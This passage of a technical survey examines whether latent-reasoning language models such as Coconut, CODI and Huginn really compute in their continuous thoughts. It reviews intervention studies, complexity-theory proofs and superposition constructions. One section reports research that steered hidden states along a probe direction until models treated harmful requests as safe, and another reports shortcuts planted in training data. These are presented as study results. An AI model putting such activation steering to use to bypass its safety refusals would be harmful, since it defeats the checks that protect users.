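A better test would make the word and the *earlier* hidden states disagree. In the graph problem, suppose the model is about to write "C leads to E". The program could exchange "E" and "H" in the hidden states before that point, as in the spider experiment, and separately force the model to write either E or H. The hidden states after the word would then develop freely. From E the route goes on to G, and from H it goes to F, so the answer shows which version the model followed:

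| Earlier hidden states | Written word | Answer if the word carries the result | Answer if the earlier states carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | G | G |
| E | H | F | G |
| H | E | G | F |
| H | H | F | F |

The first and last rows check that the interventions work, and the middle two test whether the answer follows the word or the earlier states. All four runs use the same number of tokens and forward passes, so none gets more computation. The program would also need to hide the link C→E from every position after the word, or the model could look it up again and answer G regardless of the word and the earlier states. A random change of the same size to the earlier states would show how much of the effect came from disruption alone.

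Researchers could then repeat the test with longer and longer routes. A model can work out a short route before it writes anything, so its answer might follow the hidden states from before the first word. Those states can't contain the later results of a route with more steps than one forward pass can handle, so on such routes the answer should increasingly follow the text. The route length at which this shift happens would show how many steps the model can work out before writing them down.

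## Do models trained to think in vectors take real steps?

Coconut and CODI write nothing between the question and the answer, so any intermediate results must be in their hidden states. But their continuous thoughts might not contain any. A model could work out the whole answer in the forward pass that reads the question, which would make the thoughts unnecessary. It could also rely on a *shortcut*, a pattern in its training data that usually leads to the right answer without the intermediate steps. For example, in graph problems the correct candidate might tend to have more links leading into it.

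### Logic problems that need no thoughts

Coconut's best results are on ProsQA, whose route-finding problems take three to six steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI models on ProsQA, starting from GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They ended latent mode early, after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. The models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. By contrast, a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps needed about 92 per cent of them to reach its usual answer.

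Yet the GPT-2 version of Coconut solved 98 per cent of the problems, while a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately solved 76 per cent. Only Coconut, however, had learned from written solutions. To separate the effect of that training from the effect of continuous thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, and after continuous thoughts. On ProsQA, the accuracy of direct answers was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy after continuous thoughts. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the solutions, after which one pass is enough.

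A model that doesn't need its thoughts might still use them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a GPT-2 model's thoughts from one problem into its run on another with a different answer. If the thoughts carried the result, the second run should have moved towards the first problem's answer. On ProsQA it didn't, but copying the hidden states at the question's tokens had a large effect.

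Aswal and colleagues also re-examined the evidence that Coconut searches the graph. Hao and colleagues had made the model switch back to words after each thought and measured the probability it gave to each point in the graph. With each thought, the probability moved outwards from the start and concentrated on points that led to the target. Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern but found it just as clearly in a control model that had the same staged training and used fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so that nothing fed back from one position to the next. When they mixed up the training stages for some examples, the pattern reversed, yet the model still solved 96 per cent of the problems. The pattern is therefore poor evidence of a search that works by feeding thoughts back.

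Cheng and Zhang's clearest evidence of search came from a model that had no access to the question while it answered. Coconut has access to the question throughout, so it has less need to store information in its thoughts.

### Swapped thoughts and planted shortcuts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use five thoughts, then replaced the thoughts for each MMLU question with those from a different question. Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed, from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent. Swapping written chains of thought lowered it from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent.

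They also used a probe to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and pushed hidden states along it until the model treated a harmful request as safe. In Llama 3 8B, this worked for 50 per cent of requests when they changed the states at the written steps, and for 5 per cent when they changed the thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 12 and 10 per cent.

These tests are unfair to Coconut. The models had learned to use thoughts only on PrOntoQA, an easier relative of ProsQA, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that PrOntoQA also can be solved without them. Nothing in that training would make the thoughts useful for exam questions or harmful requests. A written chain from another question, however, may name an answer option that the model then copies.

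In other tests, Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. They first rearranged the MMLU options so that C was correct in about 75 per cent of the training questions. On a balanced test, about 70 per cent of the resulting model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 per cent for a model trained on the original data.

They then used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They added a passage to each training question with a lot of information related to the correct answer, without identifying that answer as correct. The trained model got nearly every test question right with such a passage, but only 13 per cent without one. When the passage was about a wrong answer, accuracy fell almost to zero.

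Coconut's training doesn't prevent shortcuts, but these tests don't show that continuous thoughts encourage them. Testing that would require training a model with written steps on the same data for just as long. The only comparison with written steps comes from the first pass through the training data, before continuous thoughts replaced any text. After that pass, the misleading passages accounted for 20 per cent of the errors on HotpotQA. From the second pass onwards, they accounted for nearly all of them. The second pass introduced continuous thoughts but also gave the model more practice on the flawed data, and either could have caused the rise.

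### A chess model that ignores the content of its thoughts

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to explain a chess position in five written sections and then choose a move. Coconut-style staged training replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal moves and then good ones, raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent. Kshirsagar replaced or removed the thoughts in five ways and compared the results with the unchanged model's, using the same 100 positions before and after the reinforcement learning.

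| What the model got in place of its thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other positions | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the four places removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Vectors of zeros | 1% | 9% |

The unchanged model scored 58 per cent here rather than 61 because results varied slightly between runs. The fixed vector and the noise contain no information about the board, yet the model played as well with them as with its own thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement comes from the trained weights and not from anything the model works out in its thoughts. One kind of intervention isn't enough to test this. Zeros alone would have suggested that the thoughts were essential, but the model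 had never encountered a vector of zeros, and such an input can disrupt everything that follows.

The experiment does not address the possibility that the model reasoned in the other three sections, which it still wrote before choosing its move. When staged training replaced a third section, legal moves fell to 19 per cent, which suggests that the model relied partly on the text. The model may also have done little chess reasoning, since at every stage it chose the same move as Stockfish, a strong chess program, only 9 or 10 per cent of the time.

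### Arithmetic, where the thoughts matter

Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts from models based on GPT-2 and got a very different result on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

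Copying all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into another also moved Coconut and CODI strongly towards the first problem's answer, so the thoughts affect the models' answers on this task.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined what the thoughts contained by converting each one into the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled. They then searched these tokens for a complete correct solution in which every number came before the results that depend on it. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's top tokens included 30, then 40, then the total, 70.

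Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution for 93 per cent of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and for 71 per cent of those that CODI did. For comparison, they searched for five solutions borrowed from other problems, and found at least one in only 7 per cent of cases for Coconut and 2 per cent for CODI. Both searches could take numbers directly from the question. When every number had to appear in the thoughts, the rates for complete solutions fell to 65 per cent for Coconut and 8 per cent for CODI. CODI's thoughts apparently held results but rarely the numbers given in the question.

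Longer solutions were harder to find. The share found fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones in Coconut, and from 85 to 20 per cent in CODI, although each model had answered at most 20 five-step problems correctly. Some failures came from the method, which can miss decimals and valid solutions that aren't on its list. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that needs no list. It proposes steps and checks that the decoded tokens change as expected when the prompt changes. It found a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

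The thoughts therefore contain real intermediate results, but the model may not need to feed its thoughts back to produce those results. In Aswal and colleagues' control model, the fixed tokens revealed correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. In every model, the match between thought order and step order also weakened quickly in later thoughts.

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, which have three ways of answering, thoughts raised accuracy on arithmetic by at most 5.9 percentage points over answering directly, and in one model they lowered it by 2.4 points. This seems to conflict with Coconut's fall to 7.7 per cent. The likely reason is that a model that always has thoughts during training learns to compute its answers in them, while one that also practises answering directly learns to compute them elsewhere. Removing the thoughts shows where a particular model computes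 its answers, which needn't be the only place it could.

### How many steps CODI takes

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate result is known. Starting from $s_1 = x_1$, the model has to compute

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first calculation gives 55, which leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 50. The second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, which is the answer.

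Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model with three layers and six latent thoughts. On problems with two calculations, the intermediate result was readable at every thought, while the last input went straight to the answer position through attention. When they swapped in hidden states from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate result, the answer changed, mainly for swaps at the marker before the thoughts or at the first two thoughts.

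In problems with three calculations, both intermediate results appeared. In problems with four or more, even those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate results did. On the longest problems, giving the model up to 20 thoughts or up to seven layers didn't reliably make it work through more of the calculations.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each calculation discards. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives either 0 or 25, depending only on whether the previous result was even or odd. The model can then ignore nearly everything that came before and start late in the sequence. Modulo a prime such as 41, multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 loses no information, so the answer depends on every input. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results were no longer readable.

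Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task, built from lookup tables, that let them control how much information each step lost. However, the explanation fits the longest problems better than those with four calculations. Of the 29 multipliers that lose information modulo 50, 20 lose only whether the previous result was odd or even, so a few steps usually leave much of the earlier information intact.

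### Editing the thoughts of larger models

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to convert the models' thoughts into the hidden states that written steps produce for the same problem. The converted thoughts matched those states fairly well. Moving the thoughts towards their converted versions during a run raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems.

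Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts are faithful, compressed reasoning steps. Their other interventions suggest that the models relied on the thoughts only a little. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 per cent of answers, and replacing them with another problem's thoughts changed 2.5 per cent, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95 per cent. A small edit aimed directly at the correct answer changed 24.1 per cent, more than removing the thoughts did. Editing thoughts can therefore be an easy way to change an answer even when the thoughts normally contribute little to it.

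### What looped models settle into

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn's loops by giving the model short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and having it answer immediately. They tracked 67 correctly answered sums through 16 loops. If the model multiplied first and then added, 6 should have become prominent before 7. Instead, both the intermediate and final results rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher.

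This is weak evidence against latent steps, because Lu and colleagues' results depended on how they decoded the model's state. They got words such as "unity" and "friendships" when they applied the output matrix directly to the state after the fourth core layer, but numbers when they first passed the same state through Huginn's last two layers. They also read only the last token position, while *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) notes that ordinary models often work out the first part of a two-step question at an earlier token.

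Huginn's accuracy is more informative. Without written steps, it solved 3.1 per cent of GSM8K problems with 4 loops and 4.9 per cent with 32, with no further gain up to 256. With written steps, it solved 24.9 per cent under strict marking and 38.1 per cent under lenient marking, so the loops didn't replace written steps on these problems.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does find lasting intermediate concepts with a different readout, which uses word-linked directions like those of J-space. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third loop stays readable through all 16 because the model receives the encoded input again on every loop. In Ouro, the concept disappears between loops and the next loop recomputes it.

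*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer's state was from its state after 128 loops. Huginn, a small model called Parcae, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer in the loop reached its own state, so the models ended up repeating the same sequence of states on every loop.

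A simplified version of the update explains why supplying the input again helps:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e$$

Here $x_t$ is the state after loop $t$ and $e$ is the encoded input. If $A$ halves every difference between two states, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten loops, and the input determines which state the model settles into. Blayney and colleagues measured shrinking factors of 0.45 to 0.52 in three converted models. The formula leaves out the nonlinear part of the update and doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their states.

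A model that settles may still have taken real steps. In the graph problem, a state that recorded every point reached so far would stop changing once the search was finished. Loops after the model settles add no new steps. A settled model can also be wrong, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes whether a loop agrees with the final answer from whether it is correct.

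Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop in Ouro, Parcae and the converted Llama model repeats the stages an ordinary model goes through once. Attention spreads information between tokens in a similar pattern, and the later layers refine the next-token prediction. This looks more like improving a whole answer several times than taking one step per loop. Huginn's attention doesn't match any known pattern from ordinary models, but a probe reading its states got better at answering science questions over roughly the first ten loops, then stopped improving.

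### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a model can solve the task in one pass. After suitable training, GPT-2 can solve ProsQA in one pass, so tests on that task find that the thoughts have little or no effect. Arithmetic is harder for GPT-2, and the thoughts matter more there. Larger models can do more in one pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models trained to answer immediately solved 16.8 per cent of the arithmetic problems when based on GPT-2 and 30.1 per cent when based on the larger Llama model. This may help explain why Chang and colleagues' still larger models were so little affected by losing their thoughts.

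The training signal also matters. Coconut's thoughts are trained to help predict the remaining written steps, which encourages the model to store the numbers those steps use. CODI's thoughts are not trained this way, which could explain why Dilgren and Wiegreffe found far more of the question's numbers in Coconut's thoughts. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly finds that Coconut's thoughts form well-separated groups, while CODI's paths move between two clusters.

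CODI's intermediate results may come from its training on written solutions rather than from matching hidden states. On their longest problems, Liang and Pan could still read the late results after removing the matching, but not after also removing the training on written solutions.

### The four conditions

Applied to each family of models, the four conditions for calling a latent path reasoning give mixed results.

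| Model and task | Readable results? | In a sensible order? | Do changes alter the answer as predicted? | Does it work on new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on logic problems | Yes, but equally in a model without feedback | Yes, with the same reservation | No | Yes, but without needing the thoughts |
| Coconut on arithmetic | Yes, especially for short solutions | Partly | Partly: copying all the thoughts moves the answer | Partly |
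| CODI on arithmetic and sequential tasks | Yes, for up to three calculations in the small model | Partly | Yes, for a single intermediate result | Partly, and poorly on prime moduli |
| Huginn | Depends on the readout | No clear order on short sums | The decoding studies don't test this | Little gain from loops on GSM8K |
| Ouro and similar models | Yes in Ouro, but each loop works them out again | Within a loop, much as in an ordinary model | Too little evidence | Ouro gets worse beyond its trained number of loops |

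The fourth condition is hard to judge because most test problems closely resemble the training problems. Chang and colleagues also used GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones. CODI's accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62.1 to 17.9 per cent, and Coconut's from 50.4 to 14.1. Some of that drop reflects the difficulty of calculating with large numbers without writing out the arithmetic, even when the model chooses the right steps.

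CODI comes closest to meeting the conditions, on Liang and Pan's problems with two calculations. Even there, the intermediate result was already readable at the marker before the first thought. The model computed it across its layers, as an ordinary transformer would, and then used the thoughts to store it until the answer.

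## What can a latent path compute that a written chain cannot?

Given enough steps, a written chain can compute anything that a latent path of practical size can. But latent paths sometimes need far fewer steps because one vector, unlike a single token, can carry several intermediate results at once. The proofs of this advantage assume ideal weights, which training may never find.

### Fixed depth, logarithmic depth and polynomially many steps

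Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with the length $n$ of the input. A problem has *fixed depth* if a network of simple logic gates can solve it in a number of serial steps that doesn't grow with $n$. The network may get wider for longer inputs, but its number of gates must stay below some fixed power of $n$. These problems form the class TC⁰, which includes adding up a list of numbers.

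A problem has *logarithmic depth* (TC¹) if the number of serial steps grows in proportion to $\log n$, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of steps. One example is deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. The largest of the three classes, P, contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in *polynomially many steps*, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit is in this class.

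Each class contains the one before it, and most researchers believe that each is also larger. Nobody has proved this, so nearly every claim in this area that a method cannot compute something rests on an unproved assumption.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps in the fixed-depth class. If the classes differ, no such model can decide reachability for graphs of every size, whatever its weights.

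### What written chains of different lengths can do

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power a model gains by writing before it answers depends on how the length of the chain grows with the input.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems of fixed depth |
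| About $\log n$ | Still only problems of fixed depth |
| About $n$ | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide in one reading, such as the final order of five cups after $n$ shuffles |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The 2023 paper left open whether chains of about $\log n$ steps give a small gain, and later work showed that they do not. A chain this short has only polynomially many possible versions, so a wide enough fixed-depth network could check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

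Merrill and Sabharwal show that longer chains can solve every problem in P by using the text as the memory of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Attention adds up the earlier moves to find the current position on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. With no limit on length, a chain can simulate any Turing machine, and so compute anything a computer can. The proof uses an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches, and a slightly modified normalisation.

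A Turing machine is slow because it has to move along its tape to reach a stored item. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on an ordinary computer, but can take 10 million on a Turing machine. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a transformer can avoid most of this slowdown. It can write out a textbook algorithm of $t$ steps in about $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens, where the earlier route could take $t^2$. Their proof needs either a model whose width grows slowly with the input or an added recurrent layer.

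They prove nearly the same bound for continuous thoughts, so vectors have little advantage over text for algorithms that do one thing at a time. Latent steps also can't take a model beyond P if it runs polynomially many loops or thoughts and each one takes polynomially many operations. The whole run is then a polynomial-time computation, which a long enough written chain could also carry out.

### How loops can save steps

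A looped model can match a written chain step for step. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) show how to convert any transformer that writes $m$ tokens into a looped transformer, with a few more layers, that gives the same output after $m$ loops. The looped model receives $m$ blank positions after the input and fills in one per loop.

Filling in one position at a time wastes most of what a loop can do, since every loop updates all the positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) exploit this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* to solve reachability by doubling. Their looped transformer first records which points have a direct link. Each further round joins pairs of known routes end to end:

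$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

where $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that a route of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. In the graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and H→F, the first round finds that A reaches D and E, and that C reaches G. The second joins A–E to E–G and finds that A reaches G. This takes two rounds for a route of three links, which is a small saving, but a route of ten thousand links takes only 14.

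The model needs a lot of width for this, because in every round it considers each combination of a start, a midpoint and an end, and the construction gives each combination its own blank token. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a model with 32 layers could handle any graph with up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers any graph with up to 2.1 billion. The first would need about 2 million blank tokens and the second about $10^{28}$, so for the larger graphs the number of layers is realistic but the number of tokens is not. Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, prove a similar result for a looped model with a single layer, whose vectors grow with the number of points. They also caution that a logarithmic number of loops does not mean a logarithmic amount of work.

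In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) generalise the comparison by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. A written chain can do the calculations one by one, so its length grows with the number of calculations. They can also be grouped into levels, each of which needs only results from earlier levels. A latent path can do a whole level at once, so its length grows with the number of levels. A balanced arithmetic expression with 64 numbers, for instance, has 63 operations but only 6 levels.

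For any whole number $k \geq 1$ and inputs of length $n$, Xu and Sato prove that latent models with about $\log^k n$ steps solve exactly the problems of depth $\log^k n$. Written chains with the same number of steps solve only problems of depth $\log^{k-1} n$. So latent models are stronger at these lengths, assuming that greater depth makes more problems solvable. The proof allows the model's width to grow with $n$ and allows a different model for each $n$.

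Their small trained models show the same pattern. On graphs with 32 points, a looped model decided whether one point could be reached from another with 99.0 per cent accuracy after 6 loops. Models that wrote their steps reached 88.2 per cent with 32 steps and 100 per cent with 64. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4 per cent with 4 loops, while the model that wrote 64 steps reached 82.5 per cent. But a loop recomputes every position in the sequence, while a written step adds only one. Xu and Sato argue that the two can still be counted equally because modern hardware processes many positions in parallel, so they take a similar amount of time even though a loop requires more arithmetic.

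### The graph problem in superposition

Looped models save steps by working on many positions at once. A Coconut-style model adds only one vector at a time, so it has to save steps by putting more into each vector. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built Ouro) shows how this could work.

They construct a two-layer transformer that reads a graph as a list of links, along with a starting point and two candidates, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. It picks the right candidate after a number of continuous thoughts equal to the graph's *diameter*, which is the largest number of links on a shortest route between any two connected points. The same weights work for every graph up to a maximum size.

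In the construction, every point $v$ has an embedding $u_v$ of length one, and the embeddings of different points are at right angles, so their inner product (overlap) is zero. If $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ links of the start, the thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

For the example graph, starting from A, this gives:

| Thoughts so far | Points in the superposition | Weight of each point | Overlap with G | Overlap with F |
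|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C | $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G | $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ | 0.41 | 0 |

After the third thought, the model compares the two candidates. G has an overlap of 0.41 and F has none, so the model answers G. A fourth thought would change nothing, because no link leads from these six points to a new one.

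In the prompt, a marker follows each link, and attention in the first layer copies the link's two ends to that marker. In the second layer, attention finds the links that start at a point in the current thought. The thought that holds A, B and C has an overlap of 0.58 with the starts of A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and none with the starts of E→G and H→F. Attention therefore divides its weight among the first four links and adds a quarter of each link's end point to the thought.

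B and C now have a weight of about 0.83, while D and E have 0.25. The feed-forward network sets every weight above a small threshold to the same value and removes the rest. Normalisation then brings the vector back to length one, giving the equal mixture of A, B, C, D and E.

A written chain that follows one route has to choose between B and C first. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back, so it writes five points instead of three to reach G. A chain can avoid guessing by recording the whole search, for example "B, C; then D, E; then G", but this takes a token for every point, whereas one thought holds all the points at the same distance.

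Zhu and colleagues compare their result with a written chain of about $n^2$ steps for a graph of $n$ points, which they describe as the best known for a transformer of fixed depth. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same figure in a simplified model of attention. Each time the chain visits a point, it writes whether a link leads from there to each of the $n$ points, so visiting all $n$ points takes about $n^2$ steps.

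This is only an upper bound. Nobody has shown that a written chain needs so many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. On graphs with few links, shorter chains are possible. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes a written breadth-first search whose length grows as the number of links times $\log n$. In a graph with 1,000 points and 2,000 links, that is about 20,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves a lower bound on written steps for reachability, but for an idealised transformer whose attention reads only the best-matching positions.

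How many steps superposition saves depends on the shape of the graph. If the points form a single line, the diameter is $n - 1$, and the continuous thoughts take as many steps as writing the points down in order. Superposition saves the most steps when a graph has many branches and short routes. If every point leads to two new ones, 20 thoughts could cover about 2 million points.

### How many points fit in one vector

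Those 2 million points would need vectors of at least 2 million numbers, because a space can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. The theorem requires vectors this wide, and their width grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

Vectors can be narrower if the embeddings are only nearly at right angles, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but then the points begin to interfere. Two random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. In a superposition of $m$ such points, each member has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the thought, and a point that isn't a member has an accidental overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

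$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

The smallest GPT-2 model uses vectors of 768 numbers. At that width, each of the six points in the example would have an overlap of 0.41 against noise of about 0.04, which is easy to distinguish. With 768 points in the superposition, signal and noise would be equally large. The filter at each step has to reject every point that isn't in the set, so the signal must be well above the noise. If it has to be five times the typical noise, the vector can hold only about 30 points. Training could find embeddings that interfere less than random ones do, but interference still limits the size of a search that one vector can carry.

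A model can avoid this limit by giving more weight to promising branches and letting the others fade. This would save space but risk losing the correct route.

### Whether trained models hold several branches at once

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps, giving each point its own token. Using continuous thoughts, the model solved nearly all of them. Two models of the same size, one that wrote its steps and one that answered immediately, each solved about 75 per cent. Guessing would solve 50 per cent. A 12-layer model that wrote its steps solved 83 per cent.

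The written solutions in this training data give only the correct route, so the models that write out their reasoning saw no examples of a search abandoning a branch. In the work on hard-attention transformers, models that learned to write out a full breadth-first search determined reachability with perfect accuracy on graphs of 5 to 35 points. The weak result for written chains on ProsQA may therefore reflect what the models learned to write more than any limit of written reasoning.

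To see whether the thoughts worked as in the construction, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of each thought's second-layer attention went to different groups of links. The *frontier* is the set of points first reached at the latest step.

| Links | 1st thought | 2nd thought | 3rd thought | 4th thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at a point not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Start at any point already reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
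| Start on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Start on the frontier and lie on the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The thoughts attended mostly to links from points already reached, as the construction predicts, and their overlaps with the points' embeddings showed a similar pattern. But by the fourth thought, links on the correct route received several times as much attention as the average frontier link, so the superposition had largely narrowed to one branch.

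Training on correct routes doesn't fully explain this preference. Zhu and colleagues trained another model to predict a random frontier point at each stage instead of the next point on the correct route. It was almost as accurate and explored graphs in much the same way.

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) analyse why training would produce a mixture. The answer depends on how strongly a thought's attention responds when a point it holds matches the start of a link. Suppose a thought holds two points with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. If this strength is 2, the softmax divides attention 55 to 45 between their links. If it is 50, the division is more than 99 to 1, and one branch effectively disappears. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the strength first grows during training and then stays bounded, so several branches can keep comparable weights.

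Later evidence limits this finding to small models trained for the purpose. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition under three conditions and found signs of it only in models trained from scratch. In a two-layer model of this kind, removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. The model clearly needed them, but guessing between two candidates would score about 50 per cent, which suggests that removing them also disrupted how the model answered. Widening the vectors helped these models much more than adding layers did, as expected if crowding is the main constraint.

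The result was different for models that had first learned ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut's staged training to fine-tune GPT-2 and three other models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the readouts at the first step, so the models had found the same kind of shortcut that others have reported for Coconut on ProsQA.

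Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, which uses a fixed rule to build its mixtures from the model's probabilities. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they replaced individual mixtures with the embedding of the most probable token. The new hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They conclude that the model collapses a mixture to one token within the first few layers.

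However, most of the mixtures consisted almost entirely of one token. Their average entropy was 0.18, about the same as for two tokens with probabilities of 96 and 4 per cent, so replacing a mixture with its main token changes little. When the entropy was high, the probability was usually split between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between steps of a solution. The test therefore shows that Soft Thinking rarely gives the model several lines of reasoning to hold, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could hold them.

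### What random sampling adds

A written chain may have an advantage over a latent path, because the program running the model can draw each token at random. Saunshi and colleagues' simulation doesn't cover this case, because they assume that the model always writes its most probable token.

Random draws can be used to estimate how many solutions a problem has. Suppose 20 on-off switches have to satisfy a list of conditions. They have about a million possible settings, too many to write out, but a chain could write 1,000 random settings and check each one. If 300 satisfy the conditions, the estimate is 30 per cent of all settings, or about 315,000. This method fails when solutions are very rare, but for some problems researchers know cleverer sampling methods that still work.

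An estimate $\hat{N}$ of the true number $N$ counts as good if

$$\Pr\big[(1-\varepsilon)N \le \hat{N} \le (1+\varepsilon)N\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ that the user chooses. The number of steps may grow only polynomially with the input length, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Xu and Sato prove that, for some counting problems, written chains can meet this standard and latent paths can't. The same holds for some problems of drawing a solution at random so that every solution is equally likely.

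The proof assumes that some counts are easy to estimate with random numbers but hard to estimate without them. This is doubtful, because many complexity theorists expect that every efficient random algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If a strong form of this conjecture is true, the proved difference disappears. Written chains would still have a practical advantage on problems where people know a good random method but no good deterministic one, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula made of alternatives has, like "(A and B) or (C and not D)".

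The advantage also comes from randomness, not from language. In Xu and Sato's latent models, every step is deterministic except the sampling of output tokens. The theorem would not cover a latent model that added random noise to its thoughts, as some methods for sampling Coconut's paths do.

Xu and Sato had models randomly colour a graph so that no two linked points shared a colour. The written chains covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced a small subset of them.

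### When training can move written steps inside the model

In all these constructions, the weights are chosen by hand. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient-based training can find suitable weights for one task if it starts from written steps and removes them in the right order.

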